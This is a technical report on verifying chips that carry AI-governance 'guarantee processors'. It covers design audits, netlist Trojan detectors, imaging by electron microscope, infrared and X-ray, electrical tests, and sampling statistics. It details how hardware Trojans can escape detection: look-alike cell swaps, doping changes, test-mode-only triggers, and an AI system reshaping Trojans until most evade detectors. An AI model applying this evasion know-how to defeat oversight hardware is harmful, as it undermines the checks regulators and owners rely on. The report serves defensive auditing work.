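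In the flawed version of Park and colleagues' design, two functions could use the same hashing circuit at once, which let an attacker recover a stored key. A formal tool found the conflict in the third clock cycle after a reset. For the new version, two tools proved that two functions can never use the circuit at once, for any number of clock cycles. To check that the proof could fail, the researchers deleted one term of the safeguard, and it did. They note that they did not prove that the design leaks no secrets. Formal checks also flagged all the planted key-handling flaws, most of which the AI reviewer missed, although the researchers had added one of those checks for the experiment.

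Formal verification still requires someone to write the properties to be proved. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) list this work among the method's main limits, along with the resources needed for proofs on large blocks and the frequent need for a trusted reference. AI may reduce the work. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes agents that write properties from a specification, pass them to free proof tools, and use any counterexample to repair the design. Free tools help when the parties to an audit distrust each other, because each side can rerun the proof without buying an expensive licence. But Paria and colleagues warn that properties written by language models may refer to the wrong signal or misstate the timing, in which case the tool may correctly prove something irrelevant.

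### Test ports, boot code and firmware

Engineers link a chip's registers into scan chains so that a test machine at the factory can shift their contents out through a pin. If a scan chain includes the key register, an attacker could use it to read the key. The auditor has to find out what disables these chains, whether anyone can enable them again, and whether the key would still be there if they did. One flaw planted in the competition version of OpenTitan left test and debug functions on in chips set to the production state. Paria and colleagues found it by investigating failed simulation tests.

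Design software usually adds scan chains after the RTL stage, so a proof about the RTL does not cover them. The auditor needs to repeat the important proofs on the netlist with the test functions enabled.

Some hardware protections also depend on boot code. OpenTitan's hardware can lock the inputs from which the chip derives its keys, but the boot code has to apply the lock. An auditor can prove that a locked input never changes, but must then read the boot code to confirm that it always locks the input in time. The earliest boot code is stored in permanent memory on the chip. An outsider with the source code and the same compiler can rebuild it and compare the result, bit by bit, with the contents of that memory in the design files.

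If the maker can update the firmware, an audit applies only to the version examined. Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, has four separately versioned components: the RTL, the permanent boot code, the first updatable code and the firmware that runs afterwards. Unless an audit report states all four versions, it is unclear what the auditor examined.

### From the code to the layout

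Even perfect RTL is only useful if the later files match it. To compare RTL with a netlist, an equivalence checker pairs up the registers in the two files and proves that the logic feeding both registers in each pair computes the same function. Suppose the RTL turns output F off only when A and B are both on, or C and D are both on. The netlist might turn F on when at least one of A and B is off and at least one of C and D is off. The two versions use different gates but produce the same output for all 16 combinations of inputs. Real registers may depend on hundreds of inputs, so the checker works on the logical formulas instead of listing every combination.

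In the last step, a layout-versus-schematic program extracts the transistors and wires from the drawing and compares them with the netlist. It relies on the foundry's process design kit to identify the parts.

These programs detect changes between files, such as a gate added by compromised design software. They do not detect a backdoor that was already in the RTL, and their results depend on their settings. Engineers commonly turn off the test functions for the comparison, as Popryho and colleagues did, and the checker would then miss a Trojan that acts only in test mode. If the same company supplied the design software and the checker, an auditor would do well to run a second checker from another supplier.

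### Searching a netlist for Trojans

Some suppliers deliver a licensed block as a netlist without the RTL behind it. A million gates are too many for a person to read, so researchers have built software that searches the connections between gates for signs of a Trojan, such as the unusual wiring that tends to surround a trigger that rarely fires.

Most hardware Trojan detectors learn from TrustHub, a public collection whose biggest circuits have tens of thousands of gates. Popryho and colleagues tested three leading detectors on much larger designs. They automatically inserted harmless Trojan-like circuits into seven designs with 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes. One detector, HW2VEC, could not process the four largest designs, and from the second design onwards it did no better than chance on the most rarely active signals. The best performer was NetVGE, which the researchers had developed themselves.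 It handled the largest designs with an accuracy of 49 to 70 per cent, and it highlighted parts of the affected regions but did not pinpoint the triggers.

In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) improve on their earlier tool for finding Trojans. The new software first rewrites the whole netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters, so that identical functions look alike. It then learns which connections are normal in that design and ranks every gate by how unusual its connections are. It needs neither examples of Trojans nor a Trojan-free copy of the design. Averaged over the test circuits, a randomly chosen Trojan gate ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary gate about 84 per cent of the time, and the top tenth of the list contains 60 per cent of the Trojan gates.

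The largest design had 9.87 million nodes, of which 171 belonged to Trojans. The top tenth of the list contained 154 of those, but it was 987,000 nodes long, so an inspector would look at about 6,400 nodes for each one that belonged to a Trojan. It helps that a single suspicious gate can lead the inspector to the rest of the Trojan. However, legitimate test circuits have the same kind of odd wiring, and the study did not test how the method handles them, because its TrustHub circuits contain none. The method also does not cover analogue Trojans such as A2 or changes to the layout.

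Attackers can use the same techniques. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an AI system that kept restructuring its Trojans until 83 per cent of them evaded graph-based detectors. For now, it is sensible to use a detector's ranking to choose which parts of a design to read more closely and check with formal proofs, but a clean result is no reason to trust the design.

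### The trusted-reference problem

Even if an auditor approves the RTL and the maker publishes it, an inspector with a microscope cannot compare it with the silicon, because RTL does not specify physical shapes. The inspector needs a layout and evidence that it came from the audited RTL. This is the trusted-reference problem, and it persists mainly because foundries keep their design kits, and the layouts made with them, secret.

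The most complete remedy is to use a foundry process that is no longer secret, so that anyone can rebuild the layout from the RTL and check it. The drawback is that open processes are old. When Flashbots reviewed the options, the most advanced process with an open design kit was SkyWater's at 130 nanometres. Flashbots estimated that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much, with speed or power consumption five to ten times worse. AI chips use processes far more advanced than 28 nanometres. The larger features of old processes are easier to image, which helps an owner looking for a backdoor, but they are also easier to probe and alter, which helps an owner trying to defeat the rule.

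A foundry could instead give a committee confidential access to the layout and the kit. The members would check that the layout follows from the published netlist and that an image of a real chip matches the layout, then sign a public statement confirming both. Other inspectors could then use the image as their reference without seeing the secret files. If every member has to sign, one honest and competent member is enough to stop a false statement. But Flashbots notes that the foundry would choose the members, which limits how far anyone else can trust them. A member who refused to sign might also be unable to explain why without breaking the confidentiality agreement.

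Cryptography could, in principle, replace the committee. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. The foundry or designer would prove that it holds a layout and a kit for which both checks succeed, and anyone could verify the proof in moments. Producing the proof would take an enormous amount of computing because the checks are large programs, though a few proofs per design would be enough. The statement as Flashbots gives it also has a gap, because someone who may use any secret kit could write a false one, in which a cell labelled as an inverter contains something extra. The foundry would have to commit publicly to one kit, for instance by publishing its hash, and use it for all customers. Running the checks inside an existing secure processor would be much faster, but trusting the new chip would then require trusting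 that processor.

All the remedies require the foundry's consent. A company that keeps its layouts secret may also not want certified images of its chips to circulate, and Flashbots suggests that foundries might refuse to serve designers who produce such proofs.

One proposal requires only the RTL and netlist. It would set an upper limit on how many transistors fit into each area of the chip, leaving no room for a large hidden circuit. Nobody has worked out how to prove such limits, and they would not catch the swapped cells that Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated, which add a negligible number of transistors.

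### What OpenTitan and Caliptra publish

OpenTitan is one of the most open commercial security chips. Its licence lets anyone inspect, change and manufacture the hardware designs, software and tools, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The project runs over 40,000 tests a night and publishes the results. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) reports that each block had to pass several design and verification reviews before the project froze the RTL for its first production chip.

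The layout is closed, as are several parts that never existed as open RTL. *OpenTitan*, a page by lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project, lists analogue parts such as the entropy source and sensors, the foundry's memories and power circuits, and software from individual vendors. The closed entropy source is a problem for outside reviewers because it supplies the randomness for new keys. OpenTitan's *How we work* adds that some code tied to design software and foundry processes cannot be public, and that some test results may be confidential. Only paying members get the detailed documentation for security certification. Outsiders also can't buy the finished chips separately, so they would have to remove one from a product such as a Chromebook.

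Caliptra, a block that chipmakers build into processors and GPUs, is closer to AI hardware. It gives those chips an identity, checks their boot code and signs attestation reports. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and the industry body CHIPS Alliance (2022) oversees its open RTL, test suite and firmware. Version 2.1 of October 2025, the latest major RTL release that ABI Research describes, added post-quantum encryption and signatures. Anyone may contribute, but the four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

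Caliptra is only one block of a chip, and the rest of the chip, which supplies its power, clock and connections, is normally closed. An outsider can study how Caliptra should behave when the rest of the chip meets its requirements, but needs the chipmaker's own files to check that it does. Published code is also useful only if people review it. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) examined Caliptra's code, the RTL was not explicitly part of the assignment.

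### Why a small block is easier to audit

The difficulty of an audit grows faster than the size of the design. Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states the circuit could be in, and each additional block can interact with those already there. An accelerator also contains many speed optimisations that make its logic harder to follow and that its maker regards as trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler, and that its designers could publish it without revealing those secrets.

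An auditor would have to examine much more if a rule were built into the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small control processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The auditor would have to consider whether any of these processors could interfere with the rule. Spreading the mechanism across the accelerator makes it harder to remove but also harder for outsiders to examine, so Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to dedicated blocks whose designs the maker can publish.

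The guarantee processor may not stay small, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They suggest building some of it from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of logic that the user configures after manufacture. The configuration can be public, and because the user can arrange the same logic in many different ways, the foundry cannot know where a Trojan would have to go. Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on any result that two of them agree on.

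A separate guarantee processor also leaves the accelerator itself unexamined. A regulator may accept this if all data entering and leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, because a hidden function in the accelerator then cannot bypass the rule. The arrangement does little for an owner who fears that the accelerator corrupts results or can shut itself down, because neither kind of sabotage needs an outside connection once a trigger is in place.

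## Can a finished chip be compared with its design?

Even when an inspector trusts a chip's layout, someone still has to check that the factory built the chip to match it. The most thorough way is to take a finished chip apart, photograph its transistors and compare the photographs with the layout. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only do it to a sample.

### From a chip to a list of suspicious cells

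A chip's transistors lie between a thick slab of silicon and a stack of wiring. An inspector who starts from the front has to strip off the wiring layer by layer. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), started from the back, where only plain silicon covers the transistors. They ground most of it off with a computer-controlled milling machine, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. In these pictures the vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above, appear as bright dots.

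One picture covers only a tiny part of the chip, so the team took several thousand. Neighbouring pictures overlap by 10 per cent, and a program uses the overlaps to work out where each one belongs. The researchers then laid the chip's layout over the combined image. A view from the back is a mirror image, so they had to flip it. Small errors in joining the pictures had also distorted the combined image into a slight trapezoid, so they stretched the layout's coordinates to fit. The outlines were still slightly misaligned in places. Under the instructions for the team's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, the user checks about every fifth picture and notes the error by eye, and the program estimates the correction for those in between.

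The software can then cut out the picture of each standard cell and check it. Where the layout has a filler cell, which contains no logic, there should be no vias, so bright dots suggest that somebody has added a circuit. The software compares every other cell with a reference picture of the same type of cell from the same chip. If someone has replaced a NAND gate with a NOR gate, the two pictures should differ. A person then looks at whatever the software flags.

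This procedure needs little of the layout because the reference pictures come from the chip itself. The team's published files contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. A foundry might agree to release that much even if it would never release the contents of its cells. However, if a foundry altered every cell of one type in the same way, the reference picture would include the alteration and the software would not detect it.

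### Forty planted differences

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the layouts and the finished chips. Nobody could add a Trojan to the chips at that stage. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos instead altered the layouts after manufacture, and his colleagues searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. The software only looks for differences between a chip's picture and its layout, so it should matter little which of the two someone changed.

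Each layout had ten changes. Four replaced a filler cell with a logic cell and six replaced one logic cell with another, according to the description of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022). The four chips had 3,410,580 cells in total and were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells, and dust or debris on the chip caused 161 of them. Checking all the false alarms at one minute each would take a person about nine hours. Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the software took another two to five hours to analyse the pictures.

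All 16 added cells were among the 37 changes the team found. This is encouraging because a Trojan that adds circuitry usually adds many gates, and noticing one of them would be enough to start an investigation. Flashbots estimates that even a trigger for a single 64-bit value has more than 100 gates. The three changes the team missed were all exchanged cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had six such exchanges. With so few trials, the true miss rate for exchanges like these could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

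Puschner and colleagues thought better pictures would help. They had no clean room, and a single speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Microscopes designed for photographing chips also exist. But if some cells really do look alike, a sharper picture will not help to tell them apart.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same pictures to find out whether the fault lay with the pictures or the cells. They looked only at the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the effects of dust and noise, leaving a pattern of dots for that type.

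The similarity score for two patterns is the number of vias that coincide divided by the total number of distinct vias in the two cells. For two versions of an OR gate, 12 out of 16 coincide, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. To search for Trojans, the software compares each cell on the chip with the pattern for its supposed type and with the patterns for other types of the same width. It raises an alarm if another type fits better.

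With this method, they found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three that the original team had missed.

| Process | Cells | Area photographed | Imaging time | Exchanges found, false alarms (Puschner and colleagues) | Exchanges found, false alarms (Dorschel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 34 hours | 6 of 6, 136 | 6 of 6, 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 23 hours | 6 of 6, 6 | 6 of 6, more than 5,000 |
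| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 53 hours | 6 of 6, 11 | 6 of 6, 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 3 of 6, 343 | 6 of 6, 91 |

The many false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip came from bright specks in the images that the software mistook for vias. The older method handled that chip much better, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. The extra work is modest. Everything ran on a laptop, and the slowest step, finding the vias on the 28-nanometre chip, took 20 hours. Checking the patterns took a person two to four hours per chip.

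A perfect score on 24 exchanges is weak evidence that a careful attacker would be caught, because Moos placed his changes at random and an attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs in each cell library and tested what would happen if someone swapped one cell in a pair for the other. At 28 nanometres, the software missed most swaps within the five most similar pairs but far fewer in the other five. At 65 nanometres, it missed about a fifth or fewer of the swaps in eight of the pairs and about half in the other two.

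Seven pairs had a score of exactly 1: five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. Most consist of a gate and its opposite, such as an inverter, which flips its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Better pictures of this kind will not help tell the gates in these pairs apart by their vias. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect match, but its closest pairs scored 0.97.

The nine types of cell in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres occur about 9,600 times on the chip, which is less than one per cent of its cells. Inspection can therefore still verify almost everything else. But an attacker can choose where to strike, and these cells provide many possible targets.

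Inspectors could tell some of the look-alikes apart by stripping the chip from the front, down to the lowest layer of wiring. This probably would not separate the identical pair at 90 nanometres, because its contacts are in the same positions. Some electron-microscope techniques show doping and could separate others, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use over a whole chip. Using them only on the 9,600 doubtful cells might be affordable, but they did not try this.

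They also expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink. The average similarity between two cells was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, perhaps because cells in denser processes must follow a more regular pattern. This trend is based on only one library per process, and the libraries for the latest AI chips could be better or worse.

### Designing the look-alikes out

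Engineers can remedy this with little effect on the chip by telling their design software never to use certain cells. There is nearly always another way to build the same logic. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned a small processor at 28 nanometres without any of the nine problem types. It became 0.013 per cent larger and used 0.022 per cent more power, and its timing changed by 0.047 per cent.

A dishonest foundry would still have the banned cells in its library and could put them into the chip, but they would stand out because no cell left in the design looks like them. An outsider can also check that the designer kept to the ban, since the netlist gives the type of every cell.

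Someone has to work out which cells to ban once for each library. A designer who has the foundry's process design kit can get the via positions from it, without photographing a chip. Dorschel and colleagues would like foundries to go further and require a minimum visible difference between any two cells in a library. It would be reasonable to require such a library, or at least the ban, for a guarantee processor that outsiders are supposed to inspect.

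### What a picture from the back leaves out

Even a flawless comparison of this kind covers only the lowest layer of the chip. If an attacker joined two wires in the layers above without changing any cells, the cells would all still match. To check the wiring, inspectors have to remove and photograph each layer in turn, and each takes about as long as the first.

Comparing a chip with its design can also miss changes to doping. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, says that electron microscopes cannot see changes to doping alone, whereas Flashbots reports that researchers have detected even these with destructive methods. Both are right, because they refer to different techniques. An ordinary image does not show doping, but a specially prepared one can. Dorschel and colleagues decided against using that technique across a whole chip because of the expense.

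The published test also covered only the areas made of standard cells. A security chip depends on memories, fuses, sensors and random-number generators too. These are built differently and would need a separate comparison against drawings that show what is inside each block.

Finally, Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is harmless, so the review of the design has to come first.

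### How long would a whole AI chip take?

The smallest chip took about 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres, or roughly 37 hours per square millimetre. The silicon die of an Nvidia H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need

814 × 36 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours,

which is almost three and a half years of running day and night. A block of one square millimetre would take a day and a half.

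The comparison strongly favours a small guarantee processor, but it rests on four assumptions: imaging time grows in proportion to area, one layer is enough, no part needs photographing again because of dust, and a die hundreds of times larger than the test chips can be thinned just as evenly. Imaging time per square millimetre also varied within the study, from about 12 hours at 65 nanometres to about 50 at 40 nanometres.

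The most doubtful assumption is that images sharp enough for a 28-nanometre chip would also be sharp enough for an H100, which is made on a much denser process. If each pixel had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many, so imaging the whole die would take about 120,000 hours and imaging the square millimetre would take six days.

Microscopes can, however, scan much faster than the university laboratory did. *Multiple-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* (2015) calculates that one beam recording 20 million pixels a second, each 10 nanometres wide, could cover a 300-millimetre wafer in about a year. At that rate, an H100 would take less than five days. This leaves out the time needed to move and refocus, and the image may not be clear enough at that speed, but five days is so far below three and a half years that a large improvement is possible even with these delays. Microscopes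 with many beams can go faster still. Raith's *Large-area 3D SEM imaging* advertises a machine that automatically scans areas of several square centimetres with nanometre resolution, and an H100 is about eight square centimetres. A state or a large chipmaker could buy several such machines. The 30,000-hour figure is therefore more useful as a measure of the extra work a whole AI chip requires than as a forecast.

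People would also have to check the results. At the false-alarm rate Dorschel and colleagues had at 28 nanometres, the 91 false alarms on the one small chip would become about 77,000 on an H100. Checking each for a minute would take nearly 1,300 hours, and a denser chip would have more cells that could trigger false alarms. The images in the original study took up about 300 gigabytes for less than six square millimetres, so those of an H100 would fill more than 40 terabytes.

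Even a guarantee processor of 20 square millimetres would take one microscope a month to photograph. Petrie proposes scattering authorisation blocks across an AI chip. If their area is proportional to their share of the transistors, they would cover about four square millimetres in total and take about six days. But an inspector who photographed only the blocks would miss a circuit elsewhere on the die that lets the chip work without them.

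### Inspection that leaves the chip working

Another weakness of destructive inspection is what Huang describes as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. The inspection destroys the chip, so the one in the owner's device is always one that nobody has examined. Three other kinds of inspection can in principle close this gap, but they reveal less, cover less or need a laboratory that few people have.

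| Method | Finest detail | Equipment and speed | What it cannot show | Conflict with tamper-resistant packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Single vias at 28 nm | Microscope costing up to hundreds of thousands of dollars; about 37 hours per mm² at 28 nm | Upper wiring, look-alike cells, usually doping | The inspector has to destroy the packaging along with the chip |
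| Infrared camera | About 1 micrometre | Modified consumer camera; seconds per picture | Single gates, upper wiring, doping | A mesh or coating over the back blocks the view |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | Particle accelerator; about 40 hours for a speck a few micrometres wide | Doping | Thinning the chip first would break the protection |
| Electrical and power tests | No picture | Ordinary test equipment | Trojans that wait for a rare trigger | Locked test ports and masked power consumption hide the evidence |

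### Infrared light through the back

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which the sensor in an ordinary digital camera can barely detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a camera, lit the backs of chips with small infrared lamps and photographed the lowest layer of metal through the silicon. Laboratories had done something similar with a laser instrument that costs roughly a million dollars. Huang's version is cheap enough for a hobbyist and works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board.

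The pictures lack fine detail. In the sharpest ones a pixel covers 1.13 micrometres, about as fine as this light allows, while a typical logic gate at 28 nanometres is only 0.8 micrometres tall. The large parts of a chip do show clearly, so an inspector can count its memories, converters and input circuits, and can estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns. That is enough to catch a counterfeit, an undeclared revision or a sizeable extra block.

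Huang proposes to catch smaller Trojans by combining the camera with self-tests, in which the chip computes a checksum that depends on its internal state. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the right answer, and if the test involves enough state, that circuitry should be large enough for the camera to detect. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, because faking them would alter several square micrometres of the chip.

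That rough calculation looks optimistic for advanced chips, which can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. The 400 or so transistors of a 64-bit trigger would then fit into four square micrometres, or about three pixels. An attacker could also spread them among the ordinary gates. On an AI chip, the method can probably rule out a hidden processor but not a hidden trigger.

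A silicon lens pressed against the back of the chip gives sharper pictures. Researchers have tried to map individual logic gates this way, but *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) reports that scanning an area the size of a chip with conventional equipment would take from several hours to tens of days. This is still faster than using an electron microscope, and it does not destroy the chip.

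Infrared inspection requires a chip whose back is exposed. This is true of many phone chips and of processors in flip-chip packages, which sit face down with the back towards the cooler. Huang designed the method for owners who trust nobody else, least of all the vendor. He contrasts this with products whose vendor does not trust the owner and puts tamper protection ahead of inspection. A chip with a governance mechanism has to satisfy both the owner and the vendor.

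### X-rays

X-ray ptychography comes closest to what an inspector would want. A narrow X-ray beam scans the chip from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional picture of the wiring and transistors from the way the X-rays scatter. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) describe a resolution of 4 nanometres in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*. The group has used the method on a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Until recently, ptychography's best resolution was about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the transistors in such chips.

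Unlike a picture from the back, the result includes the upper wiring, but the sample is very small. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) that data collection took 40 hours. The method records about 14,000 points a second, so in that time it covers a cube about five micrometres wide. Covering a square millimetre would take 40,000 such cubes side by side, or 1.6 million hours. In theory a brighter source could cut the 40 hours to one. The square millimetre would then take 40,000 hours, still about a thousand times as long as with the electron microscope.

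Scanning in less detail is considerably faster. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours, a rate of about 7,500 hours per square millimetre. They could take flat pictures at 273 square micrometres a second, which would cover a square millimetre in about an hour, but a flat picture shows all the layers on top of each other. Such pictures might suit a quick comparison between two chips that should be identical.

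All of this requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few exist. Huang points out that if an owner sends a chip to one and gets it back, every courier along the way has a chance to swap it.

Some of the work described as "non-destructive" also involves physically altering the chip. Aidukas and colleagues count the ability to image intact dies among the advantages of X-rays, but *BeST* (2026) describes an experiment at the DESY research centre in Hamburg in which researchers thinned an ordinary 40-nanometre microcontroller from the back before scanning it. A device whose enclosure erases its keys when opened could not undergo this process without losing them.

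Smaller X-ray machines are improving quickly. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the team built into an electron microscope at NIST, the US standards agency. The electron beam hits a thin platinum film on the back of the chip, and the film gives off X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The team scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector, and they think two hours would have given similar quality. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, which is enough for the 160-nanometre wires in that chip but far too coarse for the wiring of an AI chip.

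They had to grind down this sample too, leaving six layers of circuitry and less than nine micrometres of silicon. Commercial X-ray scanners that leave the chip intact typically resolve details between 300 nanometres and a micrometre across. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the industry has no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres. Chipmakers would pay well for such a tool to find manufacturing faults, so security inspectors may eventually get one without funding its development.

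### Electrical and power tests

An inspector can also test how a chip behaves instead of looking at it. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, sorts these tests into three groups. Functional tests feed in data and compare the outputs with the specification. Fault-model tests assume a particular defect, such as a wire stuck at 0, and use inputs that would reveal it. Side-channel tests measure properties such as power consumption and compare them with what would be expected of an unaltered chip.

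Such tests are cheap and don't damage the chip, so every chip can be tested. They are good at finding a Trojan that is always active. Flashbots suggests feeding the chip large amounts of random data and analysing its power consumption for signs of a leaking key. However, this data will almost certainly not trigger a Trojan that activates only on one particular 64-bit value.

An inspector can in principle detect even a dormant hardware Trojan, because its trigger draws a little current and slows down the wires it connects to. On a large chip, this effect is far smaller than the normal variation between two clean chips of the same model. Measuring a small block separately makes detection more likely. The inspector also needs reference measurements for a clean chip, either from a simulation or from a chip that destructive inspection has shown to be clean. That chip has to be measured before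 the inspection, because it no longer runs afterward.

Electrical tests might work best on the changes that a microscope misses. An inverter and a buffer may look identical, but they give opposite outputs for every input, so a test that reaches the swapped cell and passes its output on to a pin will show the difference. Factories already use scan chains to try to test nearly every gate this way. Dorschel and colleagues did not try this, and they expect detection to be very hard against a skilled attacker, who can design a Trojan that changes an output only under rare conditions. They recommend electrical tests as a routine addition to physical inspection, not a replacement. The inspectors would have to run the tests themselves, because the contractor that normally does so is one of the parties under suspicion.

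The features that protect a chip's secrets also make it harder to compare the chip with its design. A finished security chip has its scan chains switched off, so an inspector cannot use them. Masking the power consumption makes a small extra circuit harder to notice.

### Inspect first, seal afterwards

Dorschel and colleagues suggest spending a limited budget first on authenticating delivery of the layout files to the foundry, restricting access to them and logging every change. Next they would ban look-alike cells, which costs almost nothing, and run electrical tests on everything. Electron microscopy comes after that because it is much more expensive, and they would reserve techniques that show doping for cases that justify the further expense.

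Infrared imaging could be added to the electrical tests as a check on every chip, but in the design by Petrie and colleagues, someone would have to photograph the AI chip and its guarantee processor before the protective enclosure goes on. Flashbots notes that a second inspector can then confirm that the protection is in place, but not that the chip under it was clean. Anyone who comes later has to trust the people who were present when it was sealed. An owner who uses the chip only for their own purposes has an easier task, because they can inspect it at home and then cover it with epoxy.

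A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from random variations in manufacture. Some designs lose that secret if anyone disturbs the silicon around them. This form of protection leaves the back of the chip visible, so an infrared camera can look through the silicon. However, changes to the doping can make the secret easier to guess, and Flashbots considers these perhaps the hardest kind of Trojan to find with infrared light.

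## How many chips must be inspected, and who should pick them?

Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so an inspector must infer the condition of the chips in service from others in the same batch. The strength of that inference depends on how many chips the inspector examines, how many the attacker altered, and whether the attacker influenced which ones went to the laboratory.

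### The chance of catching an altered batch

Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of the chips in a large batch, and an inspection notices an alteration with probability d, the detection rate. A chip drawn at random exposes the attack only if it is an altered one and the inspection works, which has a probability of f × d. The chance that it exposes nothing is 1 − fd. If the draws are independent, n chips in a row expose nothing with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them gives the attack away is

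P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspection always detects an altered chip, inspecting about 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the attack. If inspection detects an altered chip only half the time, it takes about 600. If only 0.1 per cent are altered, it takes about 3,000 even with perfect inspection. A 95 per cent chance requires inspecting roughly 3/(fd) chips, where f is the fraction of chips altered and d is the probability that inspection detects an altered chip.

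| Share altered (f) | Detection rate (d) | Chips for a 10% chance | Chips for a 50% chance | Chips for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 11 | 69 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 22 | 139 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |

An attack through the foundry's masks alters every chip, so even a mediocre inspection method needs only a handful of samples. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), which covers programmable chips in military systems whose failure would do extremely grave harm, requires a full layer-by-layer comparison of only one chip. If an attack altered 1 per cent of the chips, that comparison would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching it, and NSA expects attackers at this level to affect only a subset of systems. The guidance also requires cheaper checks, such as X-rays of the package, on a larger sample. For custom chips,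 NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists detailed practices, published in August 2026, only for the lowest of the agency's three levels of assurance.

A clean result rules out less than people may assume. If 300 chips all pass a perfect inspection, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the batch is altered. A batch of 100,000 could therefore still contain almost 1,000 altered chips.

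Imaging chips also takes a lot of microscope time. At the speed of the university laboratory that photographed the 28-nanometre chip, imaging one square millimetre on each of 300 chips would take one microscope about 15 months, and imaging 300 whole H100s would take more than 1,000 years.

### When only a few chips are altered

The formula above assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. If an inspector has to destroy a good part of the batch, the calculation changes a little. Let the batch contain N chips, of which a are altered, and let the inspector destroy n. An altered chip escapes if it is among those the inspector leaves alone, which has a probability of 1 − n/N. The chance that all of them escape is approximately

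(1 − n/N)ᵃ.

The exact chance that a sample of n chips misses every altered one is the number of ways to choose n chips from the unaltered ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from the whole batch. If ten of 100,000 chips are altered and inspectors destroy 26,000, each altered chip has a 74 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance that all ten escape is about 0.74¹⁰, or 5 per cent. Destroying about 26,000 chips therefore gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the attack, at a cost of $780 million if each chip is worth $30,000. If inspection detected an altered chip only half the time, the same chance of catching the attack would require destroying about 52,000 chips.

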